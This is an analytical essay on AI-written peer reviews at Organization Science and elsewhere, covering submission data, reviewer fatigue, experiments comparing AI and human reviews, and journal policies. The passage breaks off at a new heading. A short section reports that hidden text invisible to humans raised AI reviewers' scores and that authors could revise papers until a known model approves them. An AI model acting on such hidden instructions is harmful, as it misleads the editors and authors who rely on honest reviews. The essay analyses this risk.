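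Bad papers can also reduce reviewers' goodwill. A contributor to EDHEC, a French business school, describes reviewing a largely AI-generated paper that also plagiarized earlier work. The reviewer called the experience "soul-crushing" and thought the paper should never have reached peer review.

Judging by the sample sizes in the editors' regressions, about 1,326 of the 2,022 scored papers from the 23 months before ChatGPT's release went to review. The next table converts the figures for both periods to monthly averages.

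| Papers per month | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 88 | 121 | +38% |
| Desk rejections | 30 | 57 | +90% |
| Sent to review | 58 | 63 | +10% |

Submissions rose by about 33 papers a month, but the number sent to review rose by only about 6, which explains how the load per reviewer could stay steady. The number sent to review may have risen even less, because the editors seem to have included every paper that wasn't desk-rejected, even recent ones still waiting for a decision.

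AI text accounts for only part of the increase in desk rejections. Before ChatGPT's release, editors desk-rejected about 34% of all papers. Afterwards, they desk-rejected 43% even of papers scoring below 30% for AI text. At the earlier rate, they would have desk-rejected about 617 fewer papers after the release, and papers scoring below 30% account for nearly half of that difference. Editors may have become stricter with all papers, or the papers with little AI text may have become weaker. The change of editor-in-chief and the streamlined review process, both in January 2023, could also have contributed.

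Other journals have seen a similar shift. Dahl (2026) reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that desk rejections across the journals that use ScholarOne grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while decisions on submissions grew by 43%. Over the same period, the number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, calls the burden on editors probably the least discussed consequence of the surge.

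### More editors

To handle the growth, *Organization Science* increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Gartenberg and colleagues report that these additions kept the average workload about the same for deputy editors and in some cases reduced it for senior editors.

Workloads differ widely among deputy editors, some of whom handle more than 250 papers a year. The journal has received about 1,450 scored papers a year since ChatGPT's release, so eleven deputy editors with equal shares would each handle about 130. An editor with 250 handles nearly twice that, or about one paper every working day. Deputy editors cover broad subfields, so a surge of papers in one subfield may go mainly to one person.

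The growth in submissions is a good explanation for the extra deputy editors, who see nearly every new paper. It explains less of the increase in senior editors, because their number doubled while the number of papers going to review grew by only about a tenth. The average senior editor sent about three papers a quarter to reviewers, down from about six. The journal may have wanted more specialized editors, or more time for each paper, regardless of submissions. The January 2023 changes to the review process are another possible reason.

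Even with a steady load per person, the journal now depends on more people's unpaid time. A scholar who becomes a senior editor may have less time to review for this or other journals. The AI conference AAAI absorbed its growth in the same way and on a much larger scale. Submissions to its 2026 meeting roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, and its program committee tripled to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

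Many journals would find this harder than *Organization Science*, which can offer editors prestige because business schools count papers published there. Dahl found that submissions grew fastest at small journals, which often have part-time editors and little administrative help. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were up 81% from a year earlier at journals that received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and up 20% at those that received more than 1,500.

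### How an AI-written review moves work to other people

Gartenberg and colleagues argue in an endnote that AI has made papers easier to write but increased the total work of evaluating them. They cite *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), in which Hasan, one of the four editors, and fellow management scholars Oettl and Samila argue that AI moves complexity from some people to others and does not remove it.

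Hasan and colleagues start from an older idea in social psychology that no theory can be general, accurate and simple at once. They argue that chatbots only seem to be an exception. A chatbot handles almost any task and is often right, but it is simple only for the person typing the request. Engineers take on part of the complexity when they build and maintain the system, and whoever needs the answer to be correct takes on another part by checking it. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Larry Tesler similarly argued that every software system has some complexity that designers cannot eliminate, so they have to decide who will deal with it.

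People who use AI at work often spend less time writing and more time checking its output. This is worthwhile only if checking takes much less effort than doing the task from scratch, and sometimes it doesn't. Hasan and colleagues cite a study in which legal experts spent longer reviewing a model's long and subtly flawed answers than it would have taken them to write correct ones.

A company gains from faster writing and also pays for the checking, so it has a reason to compare the two. At a journal, the reviewer saves time while the editor and the authors do the extra work. Suppose a chatbot cuts a reviewer's work on the hospital study from five hours to one. The senior editor then spends an extra hour working out what the report is asking for, and the two sociologists spend two extra hours each. The reviewer's four saved hours have created five hours of work for the others. These numbers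 are invented, but they show how using AI can make sense for a reviewer and still increase the total work.

The editor can also replace a weak report, but that takes time too. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, found in its *2026 Future of Peer Review Report* that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, or about four days per invitation. An editor who sends invitations one at a time would therefore lose about 18 days before the new reviewer starts. Disregarding the weak report is often easier, but the editor then decides with one fewer expert opinion and the authors get less advice.

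How much work shifts away from reviewers depends on what they use AI for. In a survey by the physics publisher IOP Publishing, respondents most often said they used AI to improve the flow and grammar of a finished review. *AI and peer review 2025 results* lists 73 selections for that use, 46 for summarizing the paper and 30 for translating a review into English. Only six were for generating a review from the full paper, and six for generating one from part of it. A reviewer who polishes a finished report has already done most of the work, so AI saves little time.

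Another 15 selections were for turning a simple review or bulleted list into a longer review. This use could waste effort on both sides. If a chatbot expands a reviewer's five clear objections to 1,100 words, the editor and the authors have to find those objections again. The original list would have been quicker to read and contained everything the reviewer thought.

The theory is a plausible account of peer review, but its authors did not test it on peer review. They wrote about organizations such as banks and law firms, and some of their evidence on checking comes from programmers' comments in an online forum. Much of the rest concerns models from 2025 or earlier. If newer models' output needs less checking, an AI-written review might save the reviewer more time than it takes from everyone else.

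The Organization Science AI Task Force says that editors must spend more time on each manuscript because of AI-written reviews, but neither the editorial nor its appendix contains any data on hours. The journal could test this by having senior editors record how long they spend on each decision, then comparing the times for papers whose reviews had high and low AI scores.

### Evidence of reviewer fatigue

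Editors in neighboring fields also worry about finding reviewers. Neyazi and Lawrence brought together twenty editors of journals in communication, political science and related fields on 10 April 2026, and the topics included reviewer recruitment and editorial workload. The *Organization Science* editors write in their introduction that "the humans are getting tired", but they give no figures on invitations declined or reviewers lost.

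The best recent figures come from Silverchair, which used eight years of ScholarOne records and a survey of more than 2,000 reviewers, authors and editors. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). *American Nurse* dates the fall to 2018–2025 and reports that editors needed 2.3 invitations per review at the start of that period and about twice as many now. *Organization Science* uses ScholarOne, but Silverchair's summary does not report results by journal.

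Over roughly the same period, the pool of reviewers grew by 54% and the number of invitations more than doubled. If invitations exactly doubled, the average person in the pool received about 30% more of them (2 ÷ 1.54 = 1.3). But the share of invitations accepted fell from 43% to 22%, so by this rough estimate the average person agreed to about a third fewer reviews (1.3 × 22 ÷ 43 = 0.67).

Reviewers may be refusing more requests for reasons other than exhaustion. Silverchair thinks editors often invite the wrong people. The methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, while relying on an existing relationship with the reviewer has the highest. A specialist who gets three requests a week on unfamiliar topics may decline them all without being overworked. Silverchair sells peer-review software, so it has an interest in how journals respond, but its explanation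 deserves as much attention as fatigue.

The shortage of reviewers also began before AI could have caused it, though AI may have made it worse. Franceschet, Lucas and colleagues noted in *Editor Fatigue* (2021) that reviewers accepted fewer than half of the invitations from many political science journals, which added to editors' work and made reviews take longer. Dahl says that reviewer fatigue and falling response rates came before the recent surge in submissions.

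*Organization Science* could probably measure how often people decline its invitations to review. Morley, Prunuske and colleagues (2025) did this for the journal *PRiMER*, using ScholarOne records of 2,951 invitations for 459 manuscripts between 2017 and July 2025. The same kind of data would show whether people now decline invitations from *Organization Science* more often, and whether those who reviewed for it in 2021 were still doing so in 2025.

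### Whether strain leads reviewers to use AI

Figures from Gartenberg and colleagues show that active reviewers wrote about as many reports per quarter when AI text became common as they had before ChatGPT. This gives little support to their suggestion that strain on volunteers "might partly explain" the AI text in reviews, at least for strain from reviewing for Organization Science.

The strain could come from elsewhere, since academics review for several journals and also teach and write papers. Dahl reports that submissions across ScholarOne were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and thinks reviewers use AI to manage their workloads. But reviewers who are no busier than before might also use it, because it is now available and saves time.

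Verma argues that early-career researchers are tempted to automate peer review because they do much of it and are already overburdened. In a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, 61% of early-career researchers said they had used AI in peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). That is higher than the rate for all researchers. Workload may explain the difference, but younger people may also be quicker to adopt new software.

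The same survey found that 77% of researchers in China had used AI for reviewing, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. NISO notes that reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are also more likely to accept an invitation than those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Western Europe. AI use therefore seems to be more common where reviewers refuse fewer invitations, the opposite of what we would expect if being tired of reviewing led people to do both. However, people who accept more invitations may have more reviews to write, which would give them a stronger reason to use AI. Many of them also have to write their reviews in a second language, and a chatbot helps with that even when the workload is light.

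## Whether AI reviews have to be worse than human ones

AI reviews do not have to be worse than human ones, at least as feedback for authors. In an October 2026 experiment, an AI judge and three former journal editors mostly preferred a model's reviews to those of well-paid experts. There is much less evidence that a model can advise an editor on which papers to publish.

Gartenberg and colleagues argue that AI reviews are not equal to human ones, but their evidence concerns the wording of the reviews, not their usefulness. Several experiments have tested the claim more directly by having a model review whole papers and comparing its reviews with human ones.

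### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington, of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, wanted to compare AI with human reviewing at its best. They used papers from rapidPeer, a service their institute developed to give academics feedback on drafts before journal submission. Specialists choose the reviewers, who work at other institutions and are well paid. The service asks reviewers to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and focus on helping the author. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

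The sample was all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, with their 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning setting, reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had only the anonymized paper and rapidPeer's instructions to its human reviewers. In the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

The judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 first decided which of seven areas applied to each paper: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area that applied, and scored each review from 0 to 10. Because a judge may favor whichever review it reads first, GPT-5.5 made every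 comparison in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons and the human review won none. In the other two, the judge changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that the paper's main figure appears to show 134 wins out of 134, an unexplained discrepancy that doesn't change the conclusion.

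Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases (87%). With so few judgments, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%.

The AI reviews were also more accurate. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims about each paper and counted a claim as wrong if the paper contained evidence against it. According to EconoTimes, 57 of 1,039 checks (5.5%) found an error in AI reviews written without tools, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) in human reviews. None of the AI reviews cited a fabricated source.

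A win rate near 100% shows that the judge consistently preferred the AI reviews, but not by how much. AI would win every comparison even if GPT-5.5 judged each AI review only slightly better than its human counterpart. The 0-to-10 ratings are a better measure of the size of the gap, and King and Worthington report higher ratings for AI in every area.

### The AI judge and the sample

Language models can prefer text written by other models, even those from a different company. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. The AI reviews also kept it among reviews of similar length, so neither style nor length seems to explain the result.

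The judge made its overall ranking without seeing the paper, so a fluent review full of mistakes could in principle have won. Dolan reports that in a later check, GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. The former editors had no such check and had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a review seemed specific and helpful but not whether its criticisms were right.

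Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects other objections, including that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Another is that a language model produced the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody measured how well they agreed with criteria that people would choose. Dolan, however, describes the seven areas as rapidPeer's own and says the model only selected the relevant ones. The objection about the criteria matters less for the overall ranking, which did not depend on the areas.

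Erz also notes that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington say the sample includes purely qualitative studies, but if there were only a few, the result is weaker evidence about the interview studies and theoretical papers that *Organization Science* also receives. Erz still credits the two researchers with many robustness checks and agrees that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

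King and Worthington disclosed that they helped create and run rapidPeer. This conflict of interest probably did not bias them toward their conclusion, because a service whose selling point is its human reviewers gains little from a finding that a chatbot does better.

In the study described earlier, the 45 scientists who rated reviews of Nature-family papers had the subject knowledge that the former editors may have lacked. They spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Because these raters were human, it is hard to dismiss the Harvard result as one model's bias toward another model's writing.

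### Improving a paper and deciding whether to publish it

In the Harvard experiment, a "better" review was one that gave an author better feedback on a draft. The service told its human reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal. King and Worthington did not follow the papers to see whether the AI's advice improved them.

Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, distinguishes two jobs of peer review: helping authors improve a paper and helping editors decide whether to publish it. In March 2026, Turner and two colleagues had proposed that AI should check quality and consistency while humans judge novelty and feasibility. Turner now thinks that proposal may have been too conservative about the first job. For the second job, Turner argues that deciding whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read,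 and that an accountable person should make that judgment.

AI has done less well in tests of the second job. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's own guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, human reviewers initially rejected 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%.

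Newer models can err in the opposite direction. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals had published that year. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One did so for 17.5% of the papers, another for all of them, and the other two for an average of 92.5%. An author's outcome would depend heavily on which model the journal used.

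Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst caught 17.0%. Human reviewers would miss some too, but the test did not measure how many, so it does not show that models are worse than people.

A researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* also says that AI does best on problems anyone can verify, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the text. It does worse on novelty and significance, where its opinions can border on flattery. Editors at a journal as selective as *Organization Science* need help with those judgments.

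### The AAAI-26 pilot

In the largest trial so far, held in the fall of 2025, the AI conference AAAI-26 added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI reviews contained only feedback, with no scores or recommendations, and did not replace any human reviewers.

Researchers built the system around OpenAI's GPT-5. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that reviewing the whole set took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, and that OpenAI covered the cost with donated credits.

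The organizers surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee decisions. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (+0.67) and raising points the respondent had not considered (+0.61).

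AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria. Respondents found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. People also complained that the reviews were too long.

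These ratings are less reliable than a blind comparison because everyone knew which reviews came from AI and only volunteers answered. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because they wanted detailed suggestions while reviewers wanted help reaching a verdict. Of the reviewers and senior researchers, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

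### Two medical journals with opposite results

In the comparison of 119 *BMJ Open* articles mentioned earlier, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok found that human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context. *Just Ask the Model*, a paper on AI evaluation of research, adds that the AI reviews paid less attention to interpretation and originality.

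A smaller study at a cardiology journal favored AI. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts, half accepted by the journal and half rejected, and their 77 original human reviews. They generated 41 more reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode, using one standard prompt. Two investigators put all 118 reviews into the same format and removed signs of AI style, such as numbered lists and stock headings. Two experienced editors then scored the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

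The editors gave each review 0, 1 or 2 points on seven criteria. AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and human reviews 11.4. The study reports significantly higher AI scores on five criteria: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. AI reviews also scored higher on understanding the manuscript (P = 0.031), which meets the study's own 5% threshold, so the count should be six. Only politeness showed no clear difference.

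Zancanaro and colleagues also tested the second of Turner's two jobs. The AI's recommendation matched the journal's final decision for 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), and the human reviewers' majority vote matched it for 23 of the 32 papers without a tie (71.9%). The sample is too small to establish the researchers' claim that AI is "non-inferior" on this measure. The 95% interval for the difference runs from AI doing about 26 percentage points worse to about 17 points better.

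The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. A review can score full marks for focus and precision and still make the same points as every other review, which is the weakness the *BMJ Open* comparison found. The studies also used different tools, and a standard ChatGPT review is probably less thorough than one from a mode that spends several minutes on research.

### Fooling an AI reviewer

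A model that reviews honest papers well may still be easy to deceive. Ananya (2026) reported this problem in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. *Just Ask the Model* cites simulated peer reviews in which text invisible to human readers raised the scores that models gave. Small changes in the task's wording can also shift a model's output.

The Harvard and cardiology tests provide little evidence about this risk. Researchers wrote the papers in those tests for human readers and had no reason to tailor them to a machine, so the results show how AI reviewers perform when nobody is trying to influence them. Once authors know which model a journal uses, they can keep revising a paper until that model reviews it favorably, which they can't do with an anonymous human reviewer.

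### How these results fit with the editorial

Part of the difference is due to newer models, since many reviewers at *Organization Science* probably used weaker ones than those in the Harvard test. But AAAI's well-rated reviews date from the fall of 2025, while the editors were still collecting data. A capable model was available for at least some of that period, so how reviewers used it must matter too.

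The AAAI team measured how much the review procedure matters. They had a language model insert 783 errors into papers accepted at the previous year's conference, then compared their full system with a single prompt asking for a review. The table shows the share of errors that each caught.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
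| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Other purpose-built tools also differ greatly from one another. On a test of 78 papers, *CMU Paper Reviewer* reports a precision (roughly, the share of a tool's criticisms that are valid) of 95.5% for its own system and below 60% for two public rivals. Its system raised 4.7 points per paper on average, and the rivals raised 11.1 and 18.6.

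The cardiology researchers got good reviews from an AI with one prompt and an ordinary web interface, but they gave the model the whole manuscript and asked for a complete review. Many of the reviews with AI text at *Organization Science* may have begun as a reviewer's notes. A chatbot given only those notes cannot find an error that the reviewer missed, however good the model is.

The editorial and the experiments also measured different qualities. Gartenberg and colleagues counted syllables and keywords, while judges in the experiments said which review was more useful. A review that does badly on the first measure can still do well on the second. AAAI participants complained that the AI reviews were long and tiring to read, but rated them above human reviews for finding technical errors. In the cardiology study, the investigators removed much of the formatting before the editors saw the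 reviews, so the scores don't show how easy the originals were to use.

Finally, the Harvard judges compared one AI review with one human review, while a journal collects several reviews of each paper and thousands in total. AI reviews tend to resemble one another, so a set of them can be less useful than the quality of each one suggests. Suppose three AI reviews find eight problems each, but five of the eight are the same in all three and the rest are unique to each review. Together they find 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 different problems. Three human reviewers who find only six each, with one in common and the rest unique, together find 1 + 3 × 5 = 16. Each AI review finds more problems than any of the human ones, but the editor learns of more problems from the three people. King and Worthington did not measure this effect.

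Adding one AI review to several human ones may instead widen the range of criticisms. Scalene describes a May 2026 preprint, limited to one type of data analysis, in which AI and human reviewers largely found different problems. In the AAAI survey, 46.6% of reviewers and senior researchers agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed.

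## What journals can do about AI-written reviews

A journal can set rules for its reviewers, check reviews for AI text, run an AI review of its own, or reduce the number of papers that need reviewing. In the one large test of a ban, the ban reduced AI text in reviews but did not make them better, and cutting submissions would mainly help editors. An AI review run by the journal looks more promising, though it could make reviewers' judgments less independent. Gartenberg and colleagues offer their remedies as ideas for discussion. Most of these remedies concern papers, so their effect on reviews is partly guesswork.

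### Rules for reviewers

Organization Science's *Submission Guidelines* describe the review process in detail but don't mention whether reviewers may use AI. INFORMS's *Publication Ethics* (2025) has no rule on this either. It requires authors to disclose any use of generative AI in their acknowledgements but doesn't require reviewers to disclose theirs. INFORMS leaves the matter to its 17 journals. Tang, as its vice president of publications, asked each editor-in-chief to develop a policy with the editorial board.

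One of these journals, the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, has since reversed its position. In August 2023 it told reviewers not to use generative AI at all, even to improve the language of a finished report. Its main reason was confidentiality. Nobody could guarantee where a chatbot would send or store the text, who would see it, or whether it would be used to train a later model. The ban covered the report as well as the paper, since a report can reveal the paper's contents.

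INFORMS Journal on Computing's *Reviewing and Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), last revised on 30 November 2026, no longer includes the ban. It lets reviewers use AI if the tool neither shares the manuscript nor trains on it. Reviewers remain responsible for everything in their reports.

Other INFORMS journals have different rules. Operations Research's *Generative AI Guidelines* forbid uploading a confidential manuscript to a public AI tool but allow it if the authors have posted the paper openly. That exception would be a problem at a double-blind journal like *Organization Science*, because a reviewer who looked for a public copy of the hospital study would also find the authors' names. Service Science's *Generative AI Guidelines for Authors, Reviewers, and Editors* also cite copyright as a reason for caution and require a reviewer's conclusions to be "theirs and theirs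 only". The Academy of Management, which publishes several of the field's other leading journals, tells reviewers not to upload any part of a manuscript.

Confidentiality rules do little for the quality of reviews. A reviewer could follow them and still have a private, compliant tool write the whole report. Someone who pastes two pages of careful notes into a public chatbot may break the rules but still give the editor an expert opinion. A journal that cares about both confidentiality and quality needs a separate rule on whether the reviewer or the AI evaluates the paper.

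A ban on using AI to write reviews is hard to enforce. In the ICML 2026 experiment, a complete ban reduced the share of reviews with AI text by only about a third, and area chairs rated reviews written under the ban about the same as those written under the looser policy. A journal that adopted the ban could expect somewhat less AI text and reviews of about the same quality.

Gartenberg and colleagues call bans "both unrealistic and counterproductive". The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS, 2026), however, forbids referees to use AI in formulating a report. It considers an overly strict policy less risky than an overly permissive one while the discipline has no settled view.

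A milder option is to ask reviewers to declare any AI tools they used. PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, already expects this. Sansing (2026) reports in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that some reviews there seem to be AI-written but carry no declaration, and that other reviewers declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews very quickly. The platform wants to make AI use visible without punishing it.

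One reader of the editorial told the Organization Science AI Task Force that generic disclosure boxes are "theater". It might work better to ask reviewers in ScholarOne whether they used AI to polish, translate, summarize or find criticisms. Honest answers would give the editor information that an AI score can't provide, and reviewers are more likely to answer honestly if they don't fear the consequences.

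The journal has few penalties for reviewers. INFORMS's standard sanctions are mostly for authors, such as a ban of two to three years on new submissions for a first offense. An editor can stop inviting a reviewer, but editors already struggle to find reviewers.

### AI scores as a flag

Gartenberg and colleagues propose giving editors each submission's AI score as one more piece of information. Editors would look more closely at a high-scoring submission before sending it to reviewers. They oppose automatic desk rejection, which they think would be premature and would encourage authors to game the detector.

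Editors could use scores for reviews in the same way. Suppose ScholarOne showed the senior editor handling the hospital study that one report scored 0.05 and the other 0.92. The editor could check the second report's claims against the paper, ask the reviewer to explain a vague request, or tell the two sociologists which comments to set aside. The editor should not rely on the score alone, because a careful report translated by a chatbot could also score 0.92.

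A visible score might also prejudice the editor against a good report. The journal could reduce this risk by revealing scores only after the editor has read the reports and noted which points matter.

The most detailed criticism of the editors' approach is *In defense of more and better AI* by Thiel (2026) of EDHEC. Thiel cites a footnote in the editorial, which reports that the link between AI score and rejection disappeared when the editors compared papers by the same author. Thiel concludes that the problem lies in who uses AI heavily, so measures that target AI use may miss the cause. Gartenberg and colleagues argue in the same footnote that the consequence for the journal is similar either way, since it receives too many AI-written papers.

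Thiel's argument is good for papers but weaker for reviews, where readability still dropped when comparing reviews by the same person.

Thiel also fears that detection would disadvantage scholars who are not native English speakers. The journal has tested for this bias in abstracts, and it should do the same for reviews before showing editors the scores.

Confidentiality rules can also limit the use of AI detectors. BJPS forbids sharing manuscripts with any AI and specifically names Pangram. *Organization Science* had a contract under which Pangram deleted the texts after scoring them, a protection that editors don't have when they paste a report into a public detector.

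### Rejecting bad work without proving that AI wrote it

A journal with clear rules may not enforce them. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes receiving three requests in two months to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger, who is also a journal editor, wrote to the editors each time. They replied that they would do nothing, and some said their publisher had ruled out formal enforcement.

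This is one person's experience, and Munger identified the papers by eye. But it shows how disclosure rules put people who answer honestly at a disadvantage if nobody checks the answers, and this would apply equally to reviewers.

Munger thinks journals could plausibly run every paper through Pangram and let editors decide what to do with the scores. A colleague, Drew Dimmery, worries that a detector built into a journal's procedures would stay there even as it became less useful. The two agree on a simpler remedy: desk-reject papers whose prose is not good enough, without mentioning AI. Munger estimates that sending a paper through review takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' time.

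The same principle could work for reviews. A senior editor who can't tell what changes a reviewer wants could return the report and request specific examples from the paper. The editor would not have to accuse a volunteer of anything, and would also return vague reports that people wrote without AI help. This would take the editor some time, and a few reviewers might refuse the next invitation.

Thiel's essay suggests a reason to be careful with any standard based on prose. Thiel regards the Flesch score as a measure of Anglo-American preferences, and scholars trained in other traditions may write densely about good ideas. Editors could avoid much of this problem in reviews by asking whether a comment is clear enough to act on instead of whether it reads well.

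Reviewers can also put pressure on journals. Those who join the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a public pledge, decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. Munger is already much less likely to accept requests from journals that send such papers out for review. If many reviewers did this, editors would have a stronger reason to screen papers, but until they did so, they would have more trouble finding reviewers.

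### An AI review run by the journal

In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), Bhargava, Loupos and colleagues argue that journals cannot keep AI out of peer review and should run the AI themselves. Their paper is forthcoming in *Management Science*, another INFORMS journal, where submissions rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025.

One proposal has two steps. In the first, an AI tool set up for the journal reads each new submission and lists problems of the kinds the journal has authorized it to check, such as missing information, inconsistencies or gaps in the methods, but does not recommend a decision. The authors then withdraw the paper or write a short response, without changing the paper. In the second step, human reviewers receive the paper, the AI report and the response, and write their own reviews.

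For the hospital study, the AI might flag that the number of wards differs between the text and a table. The sociologists could explain that they dropped one ward after it closed. The reviewers could then spend their time on whether the study teaches us anything new.

#### Why delays can grow suddenly

The case for changing the process rests on a simple model of a journal as a queue. Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, and each paper needs a certain number of those hours for the editor to judge it accurately enough. Together these determine the journal's capacity, μ, the number of papers it can handle per month. If papers arrive at random at an average rate of λ per month, the expected time to a decision is

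T = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Suppose a journal can handle 100 papers a month. Going from 80 to 90 submissions halves the gap between capacity and arrivals, from 20 to 10, which doubles the expected time per paper. At 98 submissions, about 22% more than 80, the gap is 2 and papers take ten times as long as they did at 80. *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls this sharp increase in delay a "capacity cliff". A journal near capacity must accept long delays, find more reviewers, or let reviewers spend less time on each paper and make more mistakes.

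*Organization Science* does not seem to have had such a sudden collapse, thanks to its extra editors and to heavier desk rejection, which the model leaves out. The formula describes what could happen if editors screened less heavily or many reviewers quit.

#### The case against hidden AI use

Bhargava and colleagues call reviewers' private use of chatbots "shadow AI." The journal doesn't know which tool a reviewer used, what the prompt was, or whether the tool's company kept the paper. Reviewers who consult similar models may make the same mistakes, and an editor who sees the same claim in two reports will take that as confirmation. If the journal supplies the AI report, it can record what the tool produced and measure how much reviewers rely on it.

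They expect this to reduce the need for private use but not to end it. A reviewer in a hurry could still ask a chatbot to turn the journal's AI report into a review.

#### How a shared report can make reviewers less independent

The model also shows how the proposal could backfire. Suppose each reviewer forms an independent estimate of a paper's quality and then mixes it with the AI's estimate, giving the AI a weight of ω (between 0 and 1). Random errors in the reviewers' own estimates tend to cancel out when the editor averages them. The AI's error does not, because every reviewer has received the same report. If σ²ᵣ is the variance of one reviewer's own error, σ²ₐ the variance of the AI's error and m the number of reviewers, the variance of the error in the average is

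ω²σ²ₐ + (1 − ω)²σ²ᵣ ÷ m

Only the second term shrinks as the journal adds reviewers. The table shows an example with two reviewers and an AI whose error variance is twice a person's (σ²ᵣ = 1 and σ²ₐ = 2). The numbers are invented, and reviewers spend the same time on the paper in every row.

| Weight on the AI report | Error variance of the average | Correlation between the reviewers' errors |
|---|---|---|
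| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Giving the AI a small weight makes the average more accurate, even though the AI is less accurate than either reviewer. At a weight of 0.4 the benefit is gone, and at 0.5 the editor would do better without the AI. Adding reviewers would not solve this, because at a weight of 0.5 the AI's error alone contributes 0.5 to the variance, so even a hundred reviewers would do no better than two people working without AI.

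Bhargava and colleagues similarly conclude that an AI can help without being better than a human reviewer. In their full model, it can also save reviewers time on routine checks, leaving them more time for harder questions.

Shared errors could be a greater danger under their proposal than they are now. If 30% of reviews involve AI and reviewers choose independently, both reviewers of a paper use it only 9% of the time. Under the proposed system, all reviewers would see the AI report. A journal could reduce this risk by asking reviewers to record a first opinion before reading the report, or by withholding it from one reviewer of each paper. Bhargava and colleagues recommend pilot experiments, which should also check how novel or risky papers fare.

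Their model assumes that the AI's errors are random, not biased. An AI that consistently undervalued unusual work would perform worse than the table suggests. The model also leaves out the time authors spend on their responses and editors spend on each paper. Leaving out editors' time matters at *Organization Science*, where editors have taken on most of the extra work.

#### Thiel's AI co-editor

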